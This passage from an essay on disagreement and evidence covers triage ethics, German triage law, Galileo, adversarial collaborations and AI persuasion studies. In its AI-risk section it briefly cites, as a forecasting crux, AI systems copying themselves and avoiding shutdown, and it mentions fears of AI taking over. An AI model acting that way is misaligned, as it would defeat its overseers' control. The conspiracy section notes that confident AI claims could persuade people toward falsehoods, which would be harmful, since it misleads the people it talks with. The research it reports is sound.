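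More people chose to toss a coin when the difference between the patients' chances was small. They may have wanted stronger evidence before favouring one patient, since a small difference in forecasts may well be an error. Or they may have thought that a small difference, even if real, was too trivial to deprive someone of an even chance, like the sore throat in Kamm's example. The respondents were given the chances as facts, which favours the second explanation, but people often doubt the numbers in a hypothetical case without saying so.

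A survey of people's preferences does not by itself give a reason to think those preferences are right. Most of the respondents had probably never needed a ventilator or lived with a serious disability, and a majority can be unfair to a minority without noticing. The results are still relevant to Taurek's coastguard argument, which depends on what policy the public would accept in advance. If people rejected a policy of saving the most lives, it would be hard to justify that policy by their consent, but most respondents in this survey seemed willing to accept it.

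### Not knowing which patient you are

Karen Huang and colleagues studied whether people's views on triage are self-serving. In their 2021 experiments, a 65-year-old patient arrives at a hospital just before a 25-year-old, and only one ventilator is left. Some participants judged whether the doctor should give it to the younger patient. Others first imagined having an equal chance of being either patient, and said what they would want the doctor to do. This is a version of the veil of ignorance, a device John Rawls made famous, in which people choose rules without knowing whom the rules will favour.

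In both experiments, which had 414 and 1,276 participants, people who had reasoned behind the veil were more likely to favour the younger patient. The effect was largest among older participants. Most of those who had not used the veil opposed favouring the young, while most of those who had used it supported doing so.

The experiments help to explain the older participants' original judgement. If a person's opinion of a rule reverses when he sets aside his age, his age was probably influencing him, and a rule doesn't become fairer because it suits the person judging it. This is a debunking explanation of his original view, but "first come, first served" could still be the right rule even if some people like it because they are old.

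It is less clear whether the experiments support the opposite judgement. Someone with an even chance of being either patient will naturally want the younger one saved, because if either would live to 80 once saved, the younger would gain 55 years and the older 15. The veil leads to that answer because it turns a conflict between two people into a gamble for one person. Taurek objected that such conflicts aren't gambles, since one patient gets all of the gain and the other all of the loss. Rawls didn't let the people behind his veil assume an equal chance of being anyone. He thought they would instead protect whoever ended up worst off.

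Reasoning from behind the veil of ignorance doesn't settle whether A or B should get the ventilator either. If A gets it, a person with an even chance of being either patient has a 32.5% chance of survival and can expect 2.25 years of life. If B gets it, her chance of survival falls to 25%, but she can expect 6.25 years. She still has to decide whether she wants the best chance of surviving or the most expected years, the question that divided the first two doctors.

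### Taboo trade-offs

People may also refuse to rank patients because they find the comparison offensive. The psychologist Philip Tetlock calls a choice between something sacred, such as a life, and something ordinary, such as money, a taboo trade-off. He calls a choice between two sacred things a tragic trade-off. In an experiment that he and his colleagues published in 2000, people read about a hospital administrator who has to decide whether to pay for an operation to save a five-year-old boy. In one version, he could instead spend the $1 million it would cost on other things the hospital needs. In another, he could instead save a different child.

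When the choice was between Johnny and the money, participants thought better of Robert if he quickly decided to save Johnny. They thought less of him if he took a long time to decide, even if he saved Johnny in the end. When the choice was between two children, they admired him more for taking his time. So people seem to judge others for considering a taboo trade-off as well as for making the wrong choice.

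A choice between A and B is a tragic trade-off, but a doctor's method can make it look like a taboo one. For example, "B scores 10.5 and A scores 2.5" sounds like a price list. This could explain why an official might say that her hospital never compares the value of patients' lives, even if she knows that it gives priority to patients with better prospects. Whatever she believes, she has a reason to deny making the comparison, because people would condemn her for seeming to do the calculation.

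The outrage isn't evidence that the calculation is wrong. Hospitals have limited budgets, and money spent on Johnny's operation can't pay for the care of other children whose names nobody knows, so what looks like a taboo trade-off may be a tragic one. The reaction may still be partly sensible, because an administrator who is comfortable pricing one child's life may go on to price others for worse reasons, and outsiders can't easily tell whether he is that kind of administrator. That would justify some distrust of Robert, but it wouldn't show that he should have ignored the other children.

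### The law in Germany

Germany's highest court, the Federal Constitutional Court, has ruled on triage twice, and people often misdescribe both rulings. Nine people brought the first case during the pandemic, fearing that hospitals would turn them away because of their disabilities or illnesses if intensive care ran short. Eight of them won in December 2021. *Risks of disadvantages for persons with disabilities in triage situations* (2021) held that lawmakers had done nothing to protect disabled people in triage and had thereby violated the constitution's ban on disadvantaging people because of disability.

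The Court required only reliable signs of a real risk that the complainants would face discrimination. It did not find that any hospital had discriminated against them, and they did not have to prove that one had. Experts had told the Court that medical staff often misjudge disabled people's lives, and the doctors' own guidelines treated frailty as a sign of poor prospects without clearly defining frailty. Because patients can't protect themselves from this kind of mistake and may die from it, the Court seems right to have accepted a lower standard of proof than a claim for damages would have needed.

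The Court also distinguished lives from life-years. Doctors may consider how likely a patient is to survive the acute illness with intensive care, because this doesn't involve judging what the patient's life is worth. They may not consider long-term life expectancy, because that would regularly put some disabled people last and would aim at "maximising human lifespans as such". The Court repeated that human dignity forbids weighing one life against another, but said that lawmakers may still set criteria for scarce treatment. It left lawmakers free to choose among criteria, procedures such as a second doctor's opinion, and better training.

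Parliament responded in December 2022 with section 5c of the Protection Against Infection Act. As the Library of Congress explains in *Germany* (2025), the section covered shortages of intensive care that were at least partly due to an infectious disease. Doctors could consider only a patient's current and short-term probability of survival, not disability, age or frailty as such. Two experienced doctors normally had to agree. Once a patient had a ventilator, nobody could take it away to give to someone else.

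Under this rule A would have got the ventilator, with a 60% chance of survival to B's 40%, and B's 30 years would not have counted. The rule did not quite maximise the number of survivors, because it ranked patients by their chance of survival with the ventilator, not by how much the ventilator would raise it. A patient whose chance would rise from 70% to 90% would have come before A, although she would benefit much less from the ventilator. If B had arrived an hour earlier and was already on the ventilator, B would have kept it. In the British survey, 58% to 86% of people were prepared to withdraw treatment in cases like that.

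Fourteen doctors challenged the section with the support of the Marburger Bund, a doctors' union. In a decision published in November 2025, the Court declared the section void. It found that the section interfered with doctors' freedom to practise their profession, which includes choosing how to treat patients. Such interference requires a valid law, and the federal parliament had no power to pass this one because the constitution leaves the subject to the sixteen states. That settled the case, so the Court did not consider whether the criteria were fair or the ban on withdrawing treatment was justified. It rejected the doctors' separate complaint about freedom of conscience because they hadn't pointed to specific treatment decisions. Two of the eight judges dissented from the decision to strike down the section.

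Each side could easily read more into the ruling than the Court had decided. *Besser spät als nie* (2025), an editorial in the regional medical journal Hessisches Ärzteblatt, welcomed the ruling because, it argued, no law can ever regulate triage. The Court didn't say that good triage needs judgement in each case, though that may be true, and it discussed how the states could pass their own rules. Germany's federal and state disability commissioners described the ruling more accurately in *Triage-Entscheidung des Bundesverfassungsgerichts* (2025), noting that the law had failed on formal grounds and calling on the states to agree on uniform protection.

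The ruling applies retroactively, so in law section 5c never existed, but the duty to protect disabled people that the Court recognised in 2021 still applies. Berlin's government concluded in *Triage-Regelungen des Infektionsschutzgesetzes für verfassungswidrig erklärt* (2025), its reply to a state legislator's question, that the states now have to legislate and should all adopt the same rules. Six months later, at a meeting in June, the states' health ministers agreed that there must be a statute that protects disabled patients and gives doctors legal certainty, according to the minutes, the Gesundheitsministerkonferenz's *Öffentliche Ergebnisniederschrift* (2026). They then commissioned a legal opinion on whether the states could pass it or whether it would have to be a federal law. In the meantime, doctors have the constitution's general ban on discrimination and their professional associations'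 non-binding guidelines.

The German Disability Council, an alliance of disability organisations, wants the new rules to go further than section 5c did. In its April 2026 *Positionspapier des Deutschen Behindertenrats zur Umsetzung der Triage-Beschlüsse des Bundesverfassungsgerichts*, the council accepted that doctors may ask whether a patient has a real chance of surviving intensive care, but said they must not compare the chances of patients who do. A and B would both qualify, and doctors could not use the difference between 0.60 and 0.40 to choose between them.

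This could be Leo's view, Mina's or Omar's. The Council says it opposes such comparisons because they carry a particular danger of discrimination, which is an objection to the forecasts and the people who make them. If that is the whole objection, a score that was accurate and equally reliable for disabled patients would answer it. But the Council also describes the patients as having equal rank, and if it means that literally, no score would make a difference. One could find out by asking the Council whether it would still oppose the comparison if everyone knew that the figures for A and B were correct. The paper doesn't say how a doctor should choose between two patients of equal rank, so she would need a coin toss or a rule such as first come, first served.

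## Can people with different standards settle a dispute?

Sally, the atheist who trusted her own way of weighing the arguments about God, couldn't defend that method without using it. Philosophers call this problem epistemic circularity. It affects everyone, because anyone who defends each standard by appealing to another will eventually run out of new ones.

Two people who share basic standards don't need to defend them to settle a dispute. If their standards differ, each can defend their own only with arguments the other has no reason to accept. A permissivist may think both people are rational, but that doesn't help them settle the dispute.

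### Bellarmine and Galileo

In 1610 Galileo looked through a telescope and saw moons going round Jupiter. Later he saw that Venus has phases like our moon's. He thought these observations supported Copernicus's claim that the earth goes round the sun. In 1616 Cardinal Robert Bellarmine, a leading theologian, warned him not to hold or defend that claim, which seemed to contradict the Bible.

The American philosopher Richard Rorty argued in *Philosophy and the Mirror of Nature* (1979) that we cannot call Bellarmine unscientific for bringing scripture into astronomy. He thought that people then were still working out what counts as evidence about the planets, and that we side with Galileo because we inherited the standards that won.

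Paul Boghossian used the same dispute in *Fear of Knowledge* (2006) to set out an argument for epistemic relativism, which he rejects. It runs roughly as follows:

1. If telescopes really are better evidence about the planets than scripture, someone must be able to justify believing so.
2. To justify it, they have to use some standard of evidence.
3. If Galileo uses his own standard, he assumes what he has to prove. If he uses Bellarmine's, he loses.
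4. So nobody can justify it, and there is no such fact. Evidence justifies a belief only relative to a standard.

The relativist adds that there are many such standards, or "epistemic systems". Kusch's *Epistemic Relativism and Pluralism* quotes Boghossian's definition of relativism, under which there are "no facts by virtue of which one of these systems is more correct" than the others.

Boghossian's main reply to the argument is that relativists use standards of reasoning too, so if circularity ruined every defence of a standard, they couldn't justify relativism either. He thinks people may rely on their own standards until they have a real reason to doubt them, such as meeting someone who uses very different ones with impressive results.

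He also denies that Bellarmine was such a person. Bellarmine used his eyes to find out whether it was raining and to read the Bible. His standards were therefore much like Galileo's, except about the heavens, and he owed Galileo a reason for that exception.

Some relativists avoid the first reply by changing what they say about justification. In his answers to critics, Boghossian considers the view that the same statement, that Galileo's observations justify Copernicanism, can be true when Galileo assesses it and false when Bellarmine does. But then neither man has made a mistake, and it is hard to see what they were arguing about.

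Boghossian's permission to rely on one's own standards is broad enough that Henry Coppée could have claimed it for the gambler's fallacy. But using a standard to check itself isn't always worthless, because some standards could fail the check. If our eyes were unreliable, we would expect them to disagree often with our hands and with other people's reports. They mostly agree, which is more likely if our eyes are reliable, so the check has a likelihood ratio above 1. A fortune-teller who asks the cards whether cards are trustworthy is about as likely to get a favourable answer whether or not they are, so her check has a ratio of about 1. A sceptic can point out that we use our senses to notice that our senses agree, but this was as much a problem for Bellarmine as for Galileo.

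The real dispute was also less neat than the philosophers' version. Vanrie and Van Dyck (2021) argue in *Boghossian, Bellarmine, and Galileo* that Boghossian's approach distorts it. Bellarmine did look through a telescope, contrary to a popular story that he refused, and in 1611 he asked the Jesuits' mathematicians about Galileo's discoveries, most of which they confirmed. Galileo was a Catholic who agreed that scripture couldn't be false but thought that people had misread it. In a letter of 1615, Bellarmine accepted that if anyone truly demonstrated that the earth moves, theologians would have to admit that they had misunderstood the Bible, but he didn't believe that anyone had demonstrated this.

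Bellarmine had a point. The phases of Venus refute Ptolemy's system, in which Venus could never look nearly full. But Tycho Brahe had proposed that the planets circle the sun while the sun circles a motionless earth, and his system leads to the same phases. The phases therefore don't favour Copernicus's system over Tycho's, which means their likelihood ratio is 1. Critics can still fault Bellarmine for letting the Church's reading of scripture decide the question until someone had a proof, since that method had no record of success in astronomy. But that criticism concerns his prior and his threshold, and Galileo could have made it in terms Bellarmine understood.

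### How deep do disagreements go?

In *The Logic of Deep Disagreements* (1985), Robert Fogelin argued that some disputes "cannot be resolved through the use of argument". People normally argue from shared beliefs and shared ways of settling questions. If they disagree about these, Fogelin thought, a reason that one person offers isn't a reason for the other. Two people might agree on every biological fact about a foetus and still disagree about abortion because one of them believes that it has an immortal soul.

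Wright points out that Fogelin made both a modest claim, that argument can't resolve these disputes, and a radical one, that nothing rational can. The second doesn't follow from the first, because people also change their minds for good reasons after living somewhere new or seeing how a policy works. Richard Feldman suggested that two people who can't find any further reasons could rationally resolve their dispute by both suspending judgement. Critics have called this resolution superficial, and it isn't always available, such as when two doctors must decide which patient gets the only ventilator.

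Lugg (1986) published the first reply to Fogelin, *Deep Disagreement and Informal Logic: No Cause for Alarm*. Lugg thought people often create common ground by talking, so they needn't have it before they start. Godden, in *Wittgenstein and the logic of deep disagreement*, likewise describes cases where reason helps resolve a deep disagreement.

A dispute is deep in Fogelin's sense only if the parties have no shared standard that bears on it, which is probably rare for questions of fact. Ann, Ben, Cara and Dev reacted differently to the reading trial, but none of them denied that trials are evidence. Even the evangelical Americans who rated reasons for religious claims ranked evidence and explanation among the best. Moral disputes are more likely to be deep. Omar, unlike Kate, thinks a fair draw matters more than the number of survivors, and no forecast bears on that disagreement. But each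 of them will have views about other cases that the other can appeal to, as Kamm did with Ruth and Sam.

### Agreeing on the test first

People who share basic standards can still disagree about every study, because it is easy to find a flaw in one after seeing its result. An adversarial collaboration is meant to prevent this. Before anyone collects data, the opponents design a study together, write down what each side expects, and agree on what each possible result would mean. A neutral colleague often settles arguments about the design. The method makes each side consider the result it doesn't expect, since neither knows which result it will have to accept.

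People with different standards can agree on a likelihood ratio but not on a prior. Suppose one researcher has a credence of 0.9 in a theory (odds of 9 to 1) and another has a credence of 0.1 (odds of 1 to 9). They agree that a certain result would be 20 times as likely if the theory is true as if it is false. When they get that result, their credences rise to 0.99 and 0.69. They still disagree, but both now think the theory is probably true.

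The most ambitious attempt so far to settle such a dispute concerned consciousness. According to global neuronal workspace theory, a person becomes conscious of something when her brain broadcasts information about it widely, and the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, is central to this. According to integrated information theory, consciousness depends on how strongly a network influences itself, and probably arises towards the back of the brain. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports a test that supporters of both theories helped to design. The researchers, called the Cogitate Consortium, registered the predictions and the criteria for passing or failing in advance. Teams with no stake in either theory collected and analysed the data.

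The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and meaningless symbols for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. The researchers recorded brain activity with two kinds of scan and, in 34 epilepsy patients, with electrodes inside the skull.

| Question | Integrated information theory | Workspace theory |
|---|---|---|
| Where can researchers detect what someone is seeing? | Predicted: at the back, with the front adding nothing. Found. | Predicted: at the front too. Found for the type of image, but mostly not for the way it faced. |
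| How long does the activity last? | Predicted: as long as the image. Found for some features, but not for the way it faced. | Predicted: a burst when the image appears and another when it vanishes. Only the first burst found. |
| Which areas work in step? | Predicted: areas at the back, throughout. Not found. | Predicted: the front and areas that specialise in faces or objects, briefly. Found only on a measure that wasn't the agreed one. |

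The workspace theory predicted two bursts, and its most serious problem was that the second was missing. None of the 655 electrodes in the prefrontal cortex showed both, although the same method detected such pairs elsewhere in the brain. The most serious problem for integrated information theory was the lack of sustained synchrony. Ferrante and colleagues gave no overall verdict and invited readers to weigh the evidence themselves.

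Both sides found support in the results. Supporters of integrated information theory said the results confirmed that the back of the brain is sufficient for consciousness. They thought the synchrony had probably gone undetected because only 12 electrodes were in the early visual areas, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. In their reply, *GNW theoretical framework and the ‘Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace’*, workspace theorists stressed that several analyses confirmed key predictions, including the first burst. Researchers are now testing the two theories on monkeys and mice. Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026) note in their plan for those experiments, *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, that the workspace theory makes no strong prediction about what happens when an image vanishes.

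That change looks like an evasion, since a theory that predicts nothing about the second burst isn't weakened if the burst is missing. It may also be a reasonable revision. The consortium had said beforehand that it could test only the theories' claims about where and when things happen in the brain, and that theorists might change those claims and keep the core. Either way, the earlier prediction is on record, so everyone can see that the theory now predicts less. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, who took no part in the study, said in Scientific American's *Where does consciousness come from?* that such a test probably won't change the proponents' minds but may shift the wider field's consensus.

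Even observers with no theory to defend couldn't conclude much about which theory is better. Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige argue in *Beyond Cortical Signatures* (2026) that a test like this counts against a prediction and every theory that shares it. To choose between two theories, researchers need a measurement on which they make opposite predictions. Suppose one failed prediction makes the first theory five times less likely relative to a third theory, and another failed prediction does the same to the second theory. The odds between the first two theories are then unchanged.

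A simpler agreement did settle one question about consciousness. In 1998 the neuroscientist Christof Koch bet the philosopher David Chalmers that scientists would discover how consciousness arises in the brain within 25 years. Koch conceded in 2023. A few months later, more than 100 scholars signed a letter calling integrated information theory, which Koch favours, pseudoscience. They said that nobody could falsify its core claims with current technology. The Cogitate results couldn't settle this dispute about standards because the experiments didn't test those claims.

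Other adversarial collaborations have ended in much the same way. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) questioned 29 scholars from 13 projects for *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*. About 34% said that they or their opponents had changed their beliefs, 24% said that nobody had, and the rest said it was complicated. None said that the results favoured the other side more than their own, and five complained that their opponents hadn't changed their minds enough. The results can't have favoured both sides in every project, although people whose theories did badly may have been less willing to answer. Almost all the respondents would still join another adversarial collaboration, and most thought the research was better than their other work.

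### Eight weeks on AI risk

The second case concerns a forecast of whether artificial intelligence will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, Forecasting Research Institute, 2024) describes a study of 22 people who disagreed about this. Eleven were worried experts and eleven were sceptics, nine of them "superforecasters", people with unusually good records at predicting events. The participants spent eight weeks reading, writing forecasts and arguing online.

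| | Median forecast before | Median forecast after | Change in odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | Divided by 1.3 |
| Sceptical | 0.10% | 0.12% | Multiplied by 1.2 |

Even these small changes weren't all due to the discussion. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts, three said they did so because politicians and the public had started paying more attention to the risk.

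Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not seem to explain their dispute. They also disagreed little about the next few years. Rosenberg and colleagues asked them to look for cruxes, questions with an answer by 2030 that would change their forecasts the most. One of the best was whether independent testers would find that an AI system could do such things as copy itself and avoid being shut down. The researchers calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

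The groups agreed more about the distant future. Both thought AI would probably outperform people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. The concerned group put the chance of some very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years at 40%, and the sceptics put it at 30%. But the concerned group's median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. They also disagreed about whether AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

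The researchers thought that some of this came from deeper differences in worldview. The two groups had different priors. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from what happened to many large animals when humans arrived. The concerned group was also readier to trust theoretical arguments with many steps, while the sceptics wanted to see dangerous abilities demonstrated. This second difference looks like the kind of difference in standards that worried Fogelin.

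This disagreement may not be basic, though. Both groups could calculate that an argument with five steps, each 80% likely given the ones before, has only a 33% chance of being sound throughout. They seem to disagree about how often such arguments have turned out to be right, which is a factual question. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest studying whether people who trust long theoretical arguments make more or less accurate forecasts. If both groups accept accurate forecasts as the test of a method, they could settle that part of the dispute without either assuming its own method is right.

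The remaining gap is large but not impossible to close. To move from 0.12% to 20%, a sceptic would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 208, which is more than two reading trials would provide but less than three. However, nobody can run a trial on this question. People with different credences can still agree on what to do if both credences are above the threshold for doing it. Some of the sceptics thought that even a 1% risk was alarmingly high, so they might support many of the same precautions as the concerned group.

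### Talking to people who believe in conspiracies

Believers in conspiracy theories seem much harder to persuade. Psychologists have often argued that such beliefs meet emotional needs or express loyalty to a group, in which case evidence should have little effect on them. Another explanation is that believers respond to evidence much as other people do but have rarely seen any that addresses their own reasons for believing.

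Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, tested whether evidence could change the minds of 2,190 conspiracy believers. Each described a conspiracy theory and the evidence for it, then discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo, which tried to change their mind. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect remained two months later. Gordon Pennycook told MIT Sloan that "evidence matters much more than we thought it did", as long as it addresses what people actually believe.

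A tailored answer can use what the believer already accepts. Suppose a man thinks explosives must have brought down the World Trade Center in 2001 because burning jet fuel isn't hot enough to melt steel. He is right about the melting point, but steel loses about half its strength at around 600°C, which a fire can easily reach, so the beams could give way without melting. This explanation addresses his reason with the same kind of fact he relied on, which a general assurance that experts have looked into it wouldn't do.

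The conversations might have worked for other reasons, such as the AI system's politeness or its air of authority. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) removed the possible causes one at a time in *Just the Facts*. Participants began at about 81 on a 100-point scale.

| Version | Average fall in belief, in points |
|---|---|
| **First experiment (1,290 people)** | |
| Standard conversation | 10.9 |
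| The AI system informs but doesn't try to persuade | 11.6 |
| Replies about half as long | 13.8 |
| Participants treat it as a debate | 11.9 |
| Participants know it will try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| No evidence or reasoned argument | 3.8 |
| **Second experiment (903 people)** | |
| Standard conversation | 14.6 |
| One tailored message instead of a conversation | 11.8 |
| Conversation about something else | 1.4 |

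Only removing facts and arguments made a clear difference. The experiments could have missed smaller effects, since each comparison in the first experiment was unlikely to detect a difference of less than six or seven points. The version without facts also contained more stories and appeals to empathy than the standard conversation. An earlier report of the first experiment, also called *Just the facts*, reported that this version had no effect, but the fall of 3.8 points was statistically significant in the revised analysis.

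The belief that a machine must be impartial doesn't seem to be why people changed their minds. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found that the conversations worked even when participants thought the AI system was a human. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, concluded that chatbots succeed even though people know they are talking to a chatbot. Trust still matters somewhat, since in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, people who had reason to think an AI system was politically biased found it less persuasive (d = −0.31). Like Dev, they may have shared everyone else's standards but doubted the source.

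*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) describes conversations about conspiracy theories about the first attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk. Republicans believed the theories more strongly at first, but the researchers found no reliable evidence that the conversations' effect differed by party.

These results are good evidence that most believers don't have radically different standards. If they gave no weight to facts, removing the facts would have made no difference. It is less clear that they had never seen the evidence before. Costello and colleagues found that people who said they had already heard many arguments against their belief changed their views about as much as those who hadn't. Perhaps the earlier arguments hadn't addressed their reasons. People who remembered those arguments as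 weak changed their views less, which could mean that they were harder to convince, or that they had already heard better answers than most people had and rejected them.

Differences in standards may also explain part of the variation. In the 2024 data, the effect was nearly four points larger for each additional standard deviation in people's scores for open-minded thinking, which includes a willingness to let evidence count against one's beliefs. But the effect was still about 12 points among people with fairly low scores.

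People can also respond to facts without judging them well. Few participants could have checked most of what the AI system told them, and the experiments didn't compare true claims with equally plausible false ones. A confident list of apparent facts might persuade someone to adopt a conspiracy theory as well as to give one up.

Most participants also kept believing. In the standard conversations, only 17% to 23% of those who began on the "true" side of the scale ended on the "false" side. A person who moved from 80.5 to 69.6, the average change in the first experiment, would have divided her odds by 1.8, little more than a single red bead would justify. That is still a bigger change than either group made in eight weeks of discussing AI risk, and the whole survey took less than 20 minutes. The most likely reason is that the AI system had a great deal of information that the believers didn't,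 whereas the forecasters had spent weeks learning what their opponents knew.

Some of those who didn't change their minds may have thought that the conspirators had planted the evidence. Someone who believes this will expect official denials whether or not there was a plot, so the denials have a likelihood ratio of 1 for them and don't count as evidence either way. They may be right about the denials, but the point about steel is harder to dismiss this way because they can check it with a blacksmith.
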